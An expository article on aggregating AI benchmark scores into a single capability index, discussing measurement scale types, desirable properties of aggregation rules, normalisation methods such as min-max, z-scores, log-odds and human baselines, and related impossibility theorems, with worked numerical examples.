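# Combining Different Benchmark Results into One AI Capability Score: Desirable Properties and Their Limits

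## One table of scores, and the properties a single number should have

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that gives each tested system one score. The tasks might be multiple-choice questions, faulty software to repair, or research-level physics problems. Developers and outside testers run new systems on dozens of benchmarks, which differ in units and difficulty and are rarely run on the same set of systems. A composite capability score combines these results into one number per system, much as a consumer price index combines thousands of prices. That number depends on both the results and the procedure used to combine them.

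Procedures for combining many results into one are much older than AI. Voting theorists have studied how to merge conflicting rankings since the eighteenth century, psychologists have long argued over what a test score measures, and mathematicians have catalogued the ways of averaging. Benchmark researchers now borrow from all three fields. The usual method is to list the properties a good procedure should have and check which procedures have them, and often none has them all.

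### What goes into the number, and why people want one

An *AI model* is the system under test, and a *statistical model* is an equation that researchers fit to data. A *task family* is a group of benchmarks or tasks meant to test the same kind of ability, such as mathematics. The *score table* has one row per AI model and one column per benchmark. An *aggregation rule* is any procedure that turns this table into one number or rank per AI model.

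Each entry in the table already combines scores on individual test items. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) splits evaluation into three steps: select the test items, score the AI model on each, and combine the item scores. If the tester selects every item, marks each one 0 or 1 and takes the average, the result is ordinary accuracy. So most of the difficulties in combining benchmarks also arise, on a smaller scale, within each benchmark.

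Real score tables have gaps because developers choose which results to publish, and few people run retired AI models on new benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says it prioritizes the leading AI models, so its coverage of smaller ones is less complete.

People want a single number mainly to compare AI models when each does better on different benchmarks. They also want to track progress over time. A benchmark *saturates* when the best AI models score close to the maximum, so it can no longer show further improvement. A composite score can continue the comparison across successive generations of benchmarks. Using its own composite score, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. That finding would be hard to support with one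 benchmark, because a test hard enough to separate the AI models of 2026 would probably have given GPT-4 and its rivals scores near zero. Companies and governments can also set obligations or limits that apply when a model reaches a certain score. Anthropic already uses a score of this type in evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, according to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

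Three such numbers were prominent in late 2026. Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fitting a statistical model to results on 41 benchmarks. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of AI models that took several of them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The evaluator METR publishes a time horizon for each AI model, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the AI model completes half the time. Unlike the other two numbers, the time horizon comes from METR's own collection of tasks and does not merge other people's benchmarks.

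### A small example

The scores in the following table are made up. Benchmark Q has multiple-choice questions with four options, P has programming tasks, and H has hard mathematics problems. Each score is a fraction of the maximum.

| AI model | Q (four-option questions) | P (programming) | H (hard mathematics) | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.507 |
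| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.503 |

AI model A scores best on the questions, B on programming and C on mathematics. The plain mean puts B first, C second and A third, with less than 0.007 between first and last. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) calls the plain mean the prevailing approach in benchmarking. The plain mean treats a difference of 0.01 on Q as the same as a difference of 0.01 on H, although an AI model that guesses at random would get about a quarter of the Q questions right and might get nothing right on H.

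### What kind of number a score is

Whether averaging two scores makes sense depends on what information the numbers carry. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. Three of its scale types matter for benchmarks.

| Scale type | What carries information | Permitted change | Familiar case |
|---|---|---|---|
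| Ordinal | Order only | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and differences | $x \to ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | $x \to ax$, with $a > 0$ | Length, mass |

A statement about measurements is technically *meaningful* if every permitted change of scale leaves its truth or falsity the same. "Today is five percent hotter than yesterday" is not meaningful, because it can be true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius. *Measurement of Pollution* (Roberts, 2009) gives an example more relevant to benchmarks. Judges rate the loudness of machines from 1 (quiet) to 5 (extremely loud). One group of machines gets 5, 3 and 1, for an average of 3. Another gets 4, 4 and 2, for an average of 3.33, so the second group seems louder. But if the scale is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the labels matters, 1 to 5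 can be replaced with 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100. The first group now averages 65 and the second 63.33, which reverses the conclusion even though the judgments are the same. Medians do not have this problem, so they are safe to use on ordinal scales, while means are not.

Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, psychologists should not average ordinal scores, but he granted the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. The more unequal the steps on the scale, the larger the error. His attitude is sensible for benchmark averages too, provided someone tries to find out how unequal the steps are.

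The scale type of a benchmark score depends on what the score stands for. As a share of tasks solved, 0.62 is a count divided by a total, and nothing about it is arbitrary. As a measure of programming ability, it is probably no better than ordinal, since nobody has shown that going from 0.40 to 0.45 takes the same gain in ability as going from 0.90 to 0.95. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, raise the same concern about comparisons across tasks. If scores are easier to improve on one task than on another, the same effort raises the average more on the first task.

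Composite scores also have scale types. Epoch AI fixed the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and describes the scale as linear, so ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. If that holds, the ECI is an interval scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One can compare that five-point gap with other gaps, but calling Fable 5.2 "three percent more capable" would be meaningless, like calling one day three percent hotter than another, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. METR's time horizons are lengths of time, so they form a ratio scale, on which "twice as long" makes sense.

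### Seven properties

Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, recommends choosing an aggregation rule by the properties one wants from it, but warns that these properties are not equally important. Some are close to compulsory, while others suit particular circumstances and may be absent from a good rule.

Let $S$ be the score table and $s_{xj}$ the score of AI model $x$ on benchmark $j$. The aggregation rule $F$ gives AI model $x$ the number $F_x(S)$, and $x$ ranks above $y$ when $F_x(S) > F_y(S)$.

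**Meaningful normalisation.** *Normalisation* is any transformation of each benchmark's scores that prepares them for combination with the others. It is meaningful if the final order stays put when someone re-expresses a benchmark in equivalent units. In symbols, let $\phi$ apply a permitted change to each column, possibly a different one for each. Then

$$F_x(S) \geq F_y(S) \iff F_x(\phi(S)) \geq F_y(\phi(S)).$$

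This property matters because a system's rank should not depend on whether a benchmark reports fractions or percentages. The plain mean of raw scores lacks this property. Suppose $x$ scores 0.60 and 0.50 on two benchmarks and $y$ scores 0.40 and 0.65. The means are 0.55 and 0.525, so $x$ leads. If the second benchmark reports percentages instead, the means become 25.3 and 32.7, and $y$ leads. Roberts gives the example of averaging each person's height and weight, where who has the higher average depends on the units. The problem also arises in practice. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares harnesses, the software through which an AI model acts on a computer, on six benchmarks. Five of them use a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers had to divide the scores on the sixth by 100 before averaging.

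Scores in the same units can still be impossible to compare fairly, though. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma-4 got 45.7% on a cybersecurity benchmark when a program extracted the answer from the model's written response, and 86.6% when the testers compared the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. Both figures are percentages on the same questions, so no rule about units would separate them. An average that mixes the two kinds of score will rank AI models partly by scoring method.

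**Monotonicity.** Doing better on one task, with all else unchanged, should never lower the aggregate. If $S'$ differs from $S$ only in that $s'_{xj} > s_{xj}$, then $F_x(S') \geq F_x(S)$. *Strict* monotonicity requires $F_x(S') > F_x(S)$. Under a rule without the weaker property, a developer could raise an AI model's score by making the model worse. A designer can create such a rule by accident, for instance by subtracting the gap between the best and worst scores from the mean to favour consistency. An AI model that scores 0.50 on both of two benchmarks then gets an aggregate of 0.50. If it improves to 0.90 on one of them, the mean rises to 0.70 but the gap grows to 0.40, so the aggregate drops to 0.30.

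The strict version, which requires the combined score to rise whenever any benchmark score rises, is easier to violate. If the combined score is an AI model's lowest benchmark score, gains on the other benchmarks don't change it. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose, and it may not matter to someone who needs an AI model without weak spots.

**Equal treatment of benchmarks.** Reordering the columns of the table should not change the combined score, so $F_x(S^{\pi}) = F_x(S)$ for every reordering $\pi$. Marichal calls this property symmetry, and voting theorists call it anonymity because voters' names don't matter. It keeps designers from favouring the benchmarks on which their preferred AI model does well. Any mean with fixed unequal weights violates it. The Artificial Analysis index does so openly, giving 15% of its weight to one evaluation of office work and 5% to another.

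This is the least compulsory property on the list. Benchmarks, unlike voters, have no claim to equal treatment, as Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) observe in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* that a uniform average implicitly treats every test item as equally valuable, which is itself a value judgement. For some purposes it is plainly the wrong one. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for professions such as law and finance, weighted by how often each capability comes up in the field's real work. An accountant has good reason to prefer such an index to one with equal weights. The definition forbids weights attached to a benchmark's name, but a rule may still compute unequal weights from the scores.

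**Decomposability.** The overall score should follow from the scores of the task families alone. If $f_1(x), \ldots, f_K(x)$ are the family scores of AI model $x$, there should be a function $g$ with

$$F_x(S) = g\big(f_1(x), \ldots, f_K(x)\big).$$

With a decomposable rule a reader can see where a total comes from, and a tester can redo one family without touching the rest. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of AI models, lists Mistral Large 4 with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category on the Artificial Analysis index. The average of the four is 26.05, and the published total is 26.0. (The two can drift further apart, because the firm freezes one component of the official total while the published value of that component may still change.)

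The median lacks this property. If one family has scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 and another has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the family medians are 0.5 and 0.3, and the median of all six scores is 0.4. Raising the 0.1 to 0.5 leaves both family medians unchanged but moves the overall median to 0.5, so the overall median can't be calculated from the family medians alone. Products cause a similar problem. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents organise scattered information, computes its main score within each task before averaging, and warns that multiplying the averaged components would give a different quantity. The difference can be large. If an AI model has components 1 and 0 on one task and 0 and 1 on another, both products are zero, so their average is zero, but the product of the average components is 0.25.

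**Independence of other AI models.** The order of two AI models should depend only on their own results. If $S$ and $S'$ contain the same rows for $x$ and $y$, whatever their other rows contain, then $F_x(S) \geq F_y(S)$ exactly when $F_x(S') \geq F_y(S')$. Otherwise, a third company's release could reverse a buyer's choice between two AI models, even if the buyer never considered the new one.

The *win rate* breaks this most visibly. It is the share of head-to-head comparisons that an AI model wins across all opponents and tasks. Zhang and Hardt construct a case with three AI models and nine tasks. On four tasks the order from best to worst is 1, 2, 3; on three it is 2, 3, 1; on two it is 3, 1, 2. AI models 1 and 2 tie for first place with ten wins each, and AI model 3 has seven. Zhang and Hardt then add a fourth AI model, which loses to AI model 2 on all nine tasks but beats AI model 1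 on three. This breaks the tie, because AI model 2 now has nineteen wins and AI model 1 has sixteen (the paper prints seventeen, but its rankings give sixteen), even though the order of the first three is unchanged on every task.

Adding a model can also reverse the order of two others in real data. Gordienko and colleagues took fifteen AI models from HELM, a large evaluation suite, and averaged their ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity on questions about world history. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all fifteen, reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects. Switching to another ranking rule would not settle the matter, since Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule using only rankings can keep the order of two models independent of the others and also meet a few other modest conditions. Some researchers simply disclose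 the dependence. *When Agents Fail*, for example, notes that its measure of harness fit is unaffected by rescaling and never falls when a harness improves, but can change with the set of harnesses compared.

**Duplicate-proofness.** Adding a copy of a benchmark should change nothing. If $S^{+j}$ is the table with column $j$ repeated, then $F_x(S^{+j}) = F_x(S)$. A near-copy should change almost nothing. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) lists this first among its requirements for an evaluation method, and requires it for copies of AI models too. It argues that evaluators can then include every benchmark without doing harm, instead of deciding by hand which to leave out.

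The plain mean fails the test because entering a benchmark twice can change the ranking. Let $x$ score 0.80 and 0.40 on two benchmarks and $y$ score 0.50 and 0.80. The means are 0.60 and 0.65, so $y$ leads. Entering the first benchmark twice changes the means to 0.67 and 0.60, so $x$ leads. Using the lowest score passes the test because a second copy of a number cannot change the minimum.

Exact copies are rare in practice, which is why the clause about near-copies matters. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that older versions of the property hold for perfect copies but guarantee nothing once a copy contains a little noise. Two candidates for near-copies are BBH and MMLU-Pro, which are among the six benchmarks on a public leaderboard. *BenchScope* (2026) examined 4,576 AI models on that leaderboard and found a rank correlation of 0.96 between the two, where 1 means identical order. This does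 not prove that they test the same thing, since AI models that are better in general will do better on both. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) warns that redundant benchmarks give disproportionate weight to the abilities they repeat, but adds that a highly redundant benchmark can be worth keeping to represent what the group has in common.

**Stability under subsampling.** Recomputing the result from a random subset of the tasks or benchmarks should change it little. Let $S_J$ keep only a random set $J$ of the columns of $S$, and let $d$ be a distance between two rankings, such as the share of pairs that trade places. Then the average of $d(F(S), F(S_J))$ over many draws of $J$ should be small. Any index contains only some of the benchmarks its makers might have picked, and a ranking that depends on the selection is weak evidence about the AI models. A rule that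 takes each AI model's highest score is unstable because one excellent result among poor ones can put an AI model on top, and that model falls when the sample omits that benchmark.

Stability is a matter of degree, and it depends on the data as much as on the rule. A common check is to leave out one component at a time. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) did this for a composite score of 42 small AI models that process images and text. Removing any component but one gave a ranking that had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the original. Removing that one lowered the correlation to 0.89. The paper concludes that no component dominates, which seems fair, though one clearly affects the ranking more than the others. Index makers can also require a minimum amount of data. Epoch AI, for example, gives no general ECI score to an AI model with fewer than four benchmark results.

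### Summarising results or estimating an ability

Some readers of a score table want a summary of how the AI models did overall on these tests. Others want an estimate of a general capability that would show up on other tasks too, and for which the tests are only partial evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a similar division among philosophers of science. Realists see measurement as estimating a property that exists independently of anyone's mind, while operationalists hold that the operations of measuring shape what the quantity means. The entry notes that the two views are in principle compatible. For benchmark scores, though, the choice between them has practical consequences.

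The plain mean of 0.507 for B is a summary of its scores. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and a critic can object that the mean is a poor choice of summary, but there is no hidden quantity that it could get wrong. The ECI is an estimate of such a quantity. Epoch AI likens it to an IQ test and intends it to capture a broad underlying capability, so it can be wrong, and its makers attach a margin of error. An estimate can also support claims about probability, as when Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. It would be odd to say that B's mean is *probably* higher than C's in the example table, because both means can be calculated exactly. That claim would make sense only if the tasks were treated as a sample from a larger pool, in which case the means would be estimates too.

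The Artificial Analysis index does not fit neatly into either of the two. It is a weighted average that summarizes nine evaluations, but Artificial Analysis presents it as "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence". Readers will naturally take a number described that way to be about more than nine evaluations.

The seven properties apply more directly to the first aim, summary, because they are conditions on a function from tables to numbers, and a summary is such a function. An estimate can reasonably violate some of them, such as independence of other AI models. Epoch AI fits all its data jointly, and notes that an AI model's value may shift slightly when results for others come in, even if its own results have not changed. That would be a defect in a summary, but it can improve an estimate, because the new results contain information about how hard each benchmark is,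 and so about how to interpret the old scores. A good estimate should also depart from equal treatment when one benchmark is noisier than another, and give less weight to the noisier one.

Missing scores make the two aims differ even more. If one AI model took only Q and another took only H, their plain means come from different tests, so comparing the means amounts to comparing the tests. An estimate can still make the two models comparable if enough other AI models took both tests. The estimate assumes that a single ability underlies the scores in both columns, and if that assumption is false, even a rule with all seven properties would not fix the problem.

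## Normalisation: putting unlike scores on a common scale

In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), NVIDIA and the Indian research lab AI4Bharat tested ten AI models on tasks in Indian languages. Google's Gemma-4-31B solved 97.77% of the mathematics problems. It scored 50.78 for translation, based on how far its text overlapped with a reference translation, and 3.77 for the correctness of its chat answers, as graded by another AI model. All ten models' chat grades lie within 1.83 points of each other, while their scores on a different translation test spread over 78.7 points. In a plain average of the raw scores, that test would therefore separate the models about 43 times as strongly as the chat grades.

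Most normalisations shift and stretch each benchmark's scores:

$$z_{xj} = \frac{s_{xj} - a_j}{b_j},$$

with $a_j$ and $b_j$ the same for every AI model. If the aggregate is the mean of these $z_{xj}$, the shift $a_j$ takes the same amount off everyone's total and cannot affect the order. The divisor $b_j$ can. A gain of 0.01 on benchmark $j$ adds $0.01/b_j$ to the total, so whoever picks $b_j$ is picking a weight, whether or not they think of it that way.

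### Raw percentages and the correction for guessing

Leaving percentages unchanged means setting $b_j = 1$ for every benchmark, which assumes that a percentage point is worth the same on each. The method is easy to check and doesn't depend on which other AI models are in the table. People also use it where the assumption is plainly false. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, point out that language benchmarks modelled on GLUE, an early multi-task suite, rank AI models by the arithmetic mean of different kinds of metrics.

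Even when every score is a percentage of correct answers, the percentages may start from different floors, as they do with the four-option questions of Q. Suppose an AI model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and picks at random among $m$ options on the rest. Its expected score is $s = k + (1-k)/m$, and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{s - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75} \text{ for four options.}$$

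The Q scores of A, B and C become 0.867, 0.733 and 0.600. Their totals over the three benchmarks become 1.467, 1.453 and 1.410, so the order changes from B, C, A to A, B, C. Dividing by 0.75 increased A's lead over B on Q from 0.10 to 0.133, while B's net lead over A on the other two benchmarks stayed at 0.12. Subtracting 0.25 did not affect the order because it lowered all three Q scores equally.

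The derivation assumes that an AI model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that always rules out two of the four options and guesses between the rest scores 0.50 and gets credit for knowing a third of the answers. More awkwardly, the correction penalises AI models that decline to guess. If a model knows 70% of the answers and leaves the rest blank, it scores 0.70, which the formula cuts to 0.60. An evaluator can avoid this by recording blanks separately. But leaving Q uncorrected assumes that guessing adds nothing to the score, which is usually further from the truth.

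### Scaling by the AI models in the table

Min-max normalisation takes its scale from the best and worst scores in each column:

$$z_{xj} = \frac{s_{xj} - \min_y s_{yj}}{\max_y s_{yj} - \min_y s_{yj}}.$$

*TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, rescales scores within each combination of competition and time budget so that the best AI model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on an AI model for tabular data, does the same for each split of each dataset. Both also reverse metrics on which lower is better, such as prediction error. This method implicitly treats the gap between the best and worst AI models tested as worth the same on every benchmark. If every AI model scores between 0.80 and 0.81, a difference of 0.01 that is quite possibly noise counts as much as the whole spread on a benchmark that really separates the models.

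In the example, min-max gives B 1.500, A 1.476 and C 1.455. Adding a weak AI model D, with 0.75 on Q, 0.30 on P and 0.05 on H, changes the totals to 1.889 for A, 1.692 for B, 1.625 for C and 0.250 for D. A now ranks above B, even though D finishes far behind both. D's 0.30 on P widens the range of scores on P from 0.22 to 0.32, so each point on P adds less to the total, which hurts B because it does well on P. D's score on Q falls inside the existing range, so A's advantage on Q counts as much as before.

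This violates independence of other AI models, so decisions that look like bookkeeping can affect the scores. For instance, *TabPFN-3* counts the tuned and default versions of an AI model as separate entrants, and an extra entrant can move the scale by setting a new best or worst score.

Z-scores replace the range with the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the column's scores spread around their mean:

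$$z_{xj} = \frac{s_{xj} - \bar{s}_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

*ScoringBench* (2026) standardises scores this way within each dataset and then averages them across datasets. It describes standardising as a correction for dataset difficulty, but the step corrects for the average level and spread of the scores, which is not quite the same thing. A benchmark may have a small spread because it is easy, because it is very hard, or because the AI models in the table happen to be alike. In a large table, one extreme score changes the standard deviation less than the range, but each standardised score still depends on the other models in the table. The totals in the example are 0.055 for B, 0.000 for A and −0.055 for C. With D in the table, they are 1.409 for A, 0.907 for B and 0.652 for C, so A and B swap places as before.

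Min-max and z-scores have the advantage of cancelling any shift or stretch already applied to a benchmark's scores, so the result is the same whether the benchmark reports fractions or percentages, and whether or not it corrects for guessing.

### Ratios, and the choice of reference machine

Computer engineers faced these problems decades before AI evaluators did. They timed machines on a set of programs, divided each time by a reference machine's time on the same program, and averaged the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of $n$ numbers) avoids them. Made-up times for two machines show the problem with the arithmetic mean.

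| | Machine X | Machine Y | Y's time ÷ X's | X's time ÷ Y's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 10 s | 30 s | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| Program 2 | 100 s | 40 s | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| Arithmetic mean | 55 s | 35 s | 1.70 | 1.42 |
| Geometric mean | 31.6 s | 34.6 s | 1.10 | 0.91 |

With X as the reference, Y takes 1.70 times as long on average, so X looks faster. With Y as the reference, X takes 1.42 times as long, so Y looks faster. Under the geometric mean X is ahead either way. The reason is that the reference cancels. If $r_j$ is the reference machine's time on program $j$, then

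$$\Big(\prod_j \frac{s_{xj}}{r_j}\Big)^{1/n} = \frac{\big(\prod_j s_{xj}\big)^{1/n}}{\big(\prod_j r_j\big)^{1/n}},$$

and the denominator on the right is the same for every machine.

A 2026 benchmarking guide from the French computer science institute Inria still cites Fleming and Wallace and treats geometric means for ratios as rather obvious. But a consistent answer can be the wrong one for a given purpose. Someone who has to run each program once will wait 110 seconds on X and only 70 on Y, so choosing by geometric mean gives them the slower machine for that job. If program 1 runs ten times as often as program 2, the totals are 200 seconds on X and 340 on Y, and X is the better choice. Seconds are already a common unit here, and the buyer needs to know the mix of programs, which normalising discards.

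Averaging ratios puts C first, A second and B third, whichever of the three is the reference. The geometric mean of the raw scores gives the same order (0.477, 0.416 and 0.367). C comes first because its 0.31 on hard mathematics is 3.1 times B's 0.10. Ratios treat a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 as equal to a rise from 0.40 to 0.80, so the benchmarks with the lowest scores tend to have the most influence. If the reference system scores 0.01 on H, an arithmetic mean of ratios depends almost entirely on H.

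### Humans and other AI models as the yardstick

Two reference points fix both a zero and a unit. Researchers who train AI systems to play Atari video games have long used a random player and a human. *EVaDE* (2025), a paper on one such training method, writes the formula out:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{agent}} - \text{score}_{\text{random}}}{\text{score}_{\text{human}} - \text{score}_{\text{random}}}.$$

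Random play gets 0 and the human gets 1, so scores in Breakout and Boxing are comparable at those two values. The comparison becomes less meaningful far above 1. If the human did little better than random play, the denominator is small, and a competent AI system can get an enormous normalised score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) re-examined published methods on 55 Atari games and found two methods with normalised scores above 50 on a single game, James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds about 0.9 to the mean over 55 games, nearly as much as human-level play on every game.

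Agarwal and colleagues recommended the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. Papers using Procgen, a set of 16 games, had divided scores by those of PPO, a standard training algorithm. A few games again dominated the mean, so Agarwal and colleagues suggested scaling by each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead.

Researchers still use human normalisation with that repair. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports interquartile means over 26 Atari games because Breakout, Boxing and Krull would otherwise inflate the average. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that the trimming removes whole games, since nearly all runs of a given game fall in the same quarter of the scores. Researchers then have little reason to improve on the games where AI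 systems do worst. The objection seems right, and it suggests that the problem is the unit of measurement, the gap between human and random scores. Trimming hides the games for which that gap is a poor unit, but it doesn't change the unit.

The ranking can also change depending on which humans take the test, even if the AI models' own results stay the same. Suppose the random scores are 0.25 on Q and 0 on both P and H, and people score 0.85 on Q and 0.80 on P. If the people who try H are students who score 0.40, C leads with a total of 2.150, followed by A with 2.083 and B with 1.942. If they are professional mathematicians who score 0.90, A leads with 1.806, followed by B with 1.803 and C with 1.719.

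AI developers can use other AI models as the two reference points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, maps a weaker reference model to 0 and a stronger one to 1 on each evaluation, and does not clip values outside that range. The developers replaced the upper reference with stronger AI models as work progressed, and they warn that aggregates are directly comparable only under the same pair of references. Their confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the reference scores, which could matter a good deal. If the two references score 0.60 and 0.62 on an evaluation, a change of one percentage point moves the normalised score by 0.5. If the generally stronger reference scores lower than the weaker one on an evaluation, the denominator (the stronger reference's score minus the weaker one's) is negative, and an AI model that improves on that evaluation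 loses points. Anyone who copies the method should therefore check that the stronger reference scores higher on every evaluation.

### Log-odds

The *log-odds* of a score $s$ between 0 and 1 is

$$\ell(s) = \ln \frac{s}{1 - s}.$$

Unlike the methods above, the log-odds transformation is nonlinear. Raising a score from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. The argument for it is that the second step halves the number of errors, which is probably harder than removing one error in fifty. The method assumes that equal steps in log-odds mean equal steps in what the benchmark measures, and that the benchmark's true floor and ceiling are 0 and 1.

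Log-odds cause problems near both 0 and 1. On a benchmark of 100 questions, going from 98 to 99 correct counts more than seventeen times as much as going from 50 to 51, so a single wrong answer key near the top can outweigh real differences in the middle. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so evaluators have to clip them, as Epoch AI does when it fits the ECI. Clipping a score of 0 to 0.01 gives log-odds of −4.6, while clipping it to 0.001 gives −6.9. That choice alone changes a total by 2.3, about three times the gap between A and B in the table below, which gives the sums under each method.

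| Normalisation | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.500 | 1.520 | 1.510 | B, C, A |
| Guessing correction on Q | 1.467 | 1.453 | 1.410 | A, B, C |
| Min-max | 1.476 | 1.500 | 1.455 | B, A, C |
| Z-scores | 0.000 | 0.055 | −0.055 | B, A, C |
| Ratio to A's scores | 3.000 | 2.939 | 3.578 | C, A, B |
| Log-odds | 0.405 | −0.321 | 0.047 | A, C, B |

Model D comes last under every method, but the other three AI models can be ranked in six orders, and these methods produce five of them. The example is a near-tie by design, so the table shows how much the ranking can vary between methods, not how much it usually does.

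### Metrics without a maximum

Some benchmarks have no perfect score. An *Elo rating*, borrowed from chess, comes from head-to-head comparisons. In the usual convention, an AI model rated $d$ points above its opponent wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

Only differences between Elo-style ratings have meaning, so someone has to fix a zero point before a rating can go into an average. Epoch AI's ECI requires scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out Elo-style benchmarks such as WebDev Arena. Artificial Analysis includes ratings from GDPval-AA, a set of 220 office-work tasks on which a panel of judges compares AI models' outputs in pairs. It fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, then freezes the ratings so that later entrants can't change earlier ones, and scales them for its index. The zero point is still a choice, and when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1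 of the index in June, it had tied the ratings to a human baseline.

An evaluator can convert a rating to a number between 0 and 1 by using the formula to compute the expected win rate against the reference. Ratings 200, 400 and 600 points above the reference become 0.76, 0.91 and 0.97. A linear rescaling would treat the 200-point steps as equal, but with win rates the step from 400 to 600 adds only 0.06, compared with 0.15 for the step from 200 to 400. Ratings are log-odds of winning in another unit, so choosing between these rescalings is again a choice between log-odds and percentages.

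Money earned is usually scored in dollars, as a ratio to a reference, or as a logarithm. If two agents earn \$2,000 and \$8,000 in a simulated business, the gap between them on a logarithmic scale is the same as between \$20 and \$80, because both are fourfold increases. That is reasonable if the money is meant to measure skill, but odd if the reader wants to know how much the agents would earn. Logarithms are also undefined for an agent that loses money. Times can be converted so that higher is better by subtracting them from a constant, which preserves the size of the differences. Taking reciprocals instead can change which machine has the better average. In the table of machines, Y has the lower average time, 35 seconds against 55, yet X has the higher average speed, 0.055 programs per second against 0.029.

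Another approach is to set an artificial maximum for metrics that have none. The *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates benchmarks rather than AI models, divides each open-ended metric by 1.25 times the best result observed, so the record holder gets 80 out of 100. When its researchers tried other factors, the rank correlation with the default ranking was always at least 0.9978, and at least 19 of the top 20 benchmarks stayed in the top 20. The factor of 1.25 therefore seems safe for ranking benchmarks. However, an AI model that doubles the best result halves every other model's normalised score.

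When metrics measure different goods, such as accuracy and running cost, an evaluator can also use an exchange rate between them. Rofin and colleagues cite Dynascore, a leaderboard score that borrows the *marginal rate of substitution* from economics, the amount of one good that a person would give up for a little more of another. This approach usefully presents the choice of unit as a value judgement.

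### What the theorems rule out

Mathematicians and economists have worked out which rules for combining scores give the same ranking when the units change. The economists' work comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's interests into one ranking. In their theorems, each person has a scale of well-being, and nobody knows how to compare one person's units with another's. The mathematics is the same if benchmarks replace people.

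Suppose every score is positive and each benchmark has its own ratio unit, so that anyone may multiply a column by any positive constant. Aczél, in *Determining merged relative scores* (1990), considered continuous rules $u$ for which the verdict $u(p) > u(q)$ always survives such multiplications, and proved that they are exactly the rules of the form

$$u(p) = h\big(p_1^{c_1} p_2^{c_2} \cdots p_n^{c_n}\big),$$

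with $h$ continuous and strictly monotonic. Logarithms make the result plausible. They turn each change of unit into a shift, and a continuous ordering that no shift can disturb has to follow a weighted sum. Monotonicity then keeps the weights from going negative, and equal treatment of benchmarks makes them equal, which leaves the order given by the geometric mean. Aczél and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, examined many combinations of scale types and conditions. The arithmetic mean was often the only rule left, and the geometric mean more often still.

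The product form depends on the scores being positive. Tsui and Weymark (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that once scores can be zero, no continuous rule can both be unaffected by the ratio unit chosen for each benchmark and satisfy strict monotonicity. Under the product, for example, an AI model with a zero on H gets zero overall, however much it improves on other benchmarks. This is a practical limitation because zeros are common on hard benchmarks.

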